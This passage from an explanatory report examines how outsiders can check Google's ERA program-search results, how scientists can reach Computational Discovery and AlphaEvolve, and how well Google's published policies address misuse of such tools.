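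On 30 April 2026, Michael Brenner told the editor that he was about to start moving the capsule's code to Google's public repository. The July copy contains the script that Referee 4 ran and the notebooks for two scientific tasks. None of the referees mention the notebooks, so the team may have added them after the review. The notebooks could partly satisfy Referee 7, who wanted full instructions for at least one of the paper's applications. Referee 6's request covered all six benchmarks, and nothing in the guide indicates that Google has met it.

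### Checking a program without repeating the search

A scientist who doubts one of ERA's results may be able to check it without the search code. The paper includes its best gene-data program in full, and the benchmark's data and the published methods' raw scores are public. A bioinformatician could run the program on the six test datasets and see whether it still beats ComBat by 14%.

Other programs take more work to check. Each of ERA's COVID-19 programs, for example, is a single function that needs other code to load the records and call it. Referee 4 reported in the first round that the published programs wouldn't run directly. The authors replied that each is a notebook containing all its code and imports, so anyone can rerun it. Both could be right if the notebooks need data files that only the team had.

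Outsiders can sometimes check ERA's results without the programs it wrote. Bracher and Funk used ERA's COVID-19 forecasts to find that revised hospital data explained most of its lead in forecasting the disease.

The search is harder to check than its results. Even with Google's complete system, an outsider would get different programs and scores from each search, so one disappointing search wouldn't refute the paper. Several searches that all fell well short of the reported scores would be stronger evidence against it. Cost is only a minor obstacle for the smaller tasks.

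The choice of model is a bigger problem. Google controls Gemini 2.5 Flash and could withdraw it. A newer model may have been trained on ERA's winning programs, which were online before the paper came out, and could score well by reproducing them. Testing the released algorithm on new problems would prevent this kind of copying and better help scientists decide whether to adopt it.

### Computational Discovery

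On 19 May 2026, Google announced Computational Discovery, a tool for scientists who would rather not assemble their own from a repository. It is a Google Labs prototype built with ERA and AlphaEvolve. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science* (2026), say it generates and scores thousands of versions of a program in parallel. They suggest using it to try out new models in fields such as solar forecasting and epidemiology, but don't explain how it divides the work between ERA and AlphaEvolve.

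The user still has to decide what counts as a good answer. The policy for Google Labs' science tools refers to "user-defined scorable metrics". The epidemiologist could leave the programming to Computational Discovery, but she would have to choose an error measure and check that the forecasts she wants score well on it.

Google first gave access to a group of trusted testers. Kohli and Matias say that Google's testers range from doctoral students to Nobel laureates and their job is to try the tools on difficult real problems. Other scientists can register their interest on the Google Labs website, and Google said in May that it would open access gradually.

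Registering for Computational Discovery may not be enough to get access. Its sister tool, Hypothesis Generation, proposes research ideas and is based on Google's AI co-scientist. According to Google's August 2026 help page, *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, scientists could get that tool only through the interest form, and filling it in didn't guarantee access. Those who got in could have at most three standard runs and one advanced run in progress, because each run uses so much computing. Computational Discovery also runs large searches, so it may well have similar limits.

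Google has since widened access to its other scientific tools. In October 2026 it said it would give 200 European scientists direct access to its leading tools, including the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). Computational Discovery may be one of those tools. In November, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* (2026) announced that Google was also giving outsiders access to a newer system, in which several AI agents work with human experts on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and software. Scientists who can't get access to Computational Discovery might try this system instead.

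AlphaEvolve is the easier of the two underlying systems to get as a finished product. The Stack reports that it became generally available through Google Cloud on 9 July 2026, after more than a year in private preview. In May, Kohli and Matias had listed AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist, but not ERA, among the tools companies were testing through Google Cloud.

The outside users that Google has named also used AlphaEvolve. IT Brief UK reports that Old Dominion University used it to search for programs that model how death rates rise with age, and that PacBio credits it with making its DNA sequencing instruments more accurate. These examples are encouraging for ERA, since the two systems reportedly perform about equally well. But Google chose which users to mention, so the examples don't show how often such projects fail.

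Most of ERA's published applications come from people close to it. Dorfman and Brenner attribute the work to Google Research scientists and their collaborators, and Brenner helped write or lead several of the projects. These researchers can ask ERA's developers for help and know from experience which scores work well. Results from trusted testers would be better evidence of what an ordinary laboratory could achieve, especially if Google published the failures too.

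### The risk of misuse

Making expert programming easier helps people who want to do harm as well as epidemiologists. In the first round of review, Referee 5 called the manuscript's lack of discussion of risks and ethics "concerning", especially because the manuscript described such broad uses for the system. The referee warned that scientific discovery can itself be dangerous, and saw little evidence that people could use the generated code safely.

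The authors agreed that there was a risk and added a passage on safety to the paper. They warn that ERA "significantly lowers the technical expertise required" for sophisticated computation, which could help people use advanced models in sensitive or dangerous fields. They attribute this risk to powerful language models and large amounts of computing in general, not to ERA in particular.

That description is reasonable but brief and abstract. It doesn't name a dangerous field, estimate how much ERA would help someone working in it, or propose any safeguards. A careful scientist can catch bad results by reading the winning code, but that doesn't stop someone from using ERA to cause harm.

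ERA's search needs a score that a computer can calculate hundreds of times. The risk of misuse should therefore be greatest for harmful tasks that a computer can test by itself, such as breaking into a simulated network, and lower for tasks where every attempt needs a laboratory experiment. A simulation could replace some of those experiments, but a design that scores well in a simulation may not work in reality.

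Withholding the remaining code would do little to reduce this risk. Before the authors released any code, Referee 7 had found the pseudocode clear enough to rebuild the search, and similar open-source systems already exist. Anyone can connect the released algorithm to a language model of their choice. The main safeguards are then those the model's developer built in, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

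Google has more control over Computational Discovery because it can choose who gets access and block users who abuse the tool. Its published rules mostly concern how people use the results. Google's Intended Use Policy for its Labs science experiments, last modified on 28 April 2026, applies to all of these tools. In it, Google tells users to review, test and adapt any code before using it, and makes them responsible for all further testing. Google also says that the tools are not for clinical use and that nobody should rely on them in ways that could put people at risk.

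These rules are sensible, but it isn't clear how they apply to disease forecasting, which Google suggests as a use for Computational Discovery. If a hospital closed a ward because a program from the tool predicted few admissions, a wrong forecast could harm patients, so the policy seems to rule out relying on the forecast in this way. The hospital could treat it as one piece of evidence and compare it with forecasts from other models, but the policy doesn't specify how much checking would be enough.

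The policy also doesn't address deliberate misuse. It doesn't mention screening dangerous requests, monitoring searches or forbidding any subjects. Google may cover these in its other policies or build safeguards into the Gemini models, but neither of its May announcements describes any such protection for Computational Discovery. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well Google guards against the risk described in the ERA paper.
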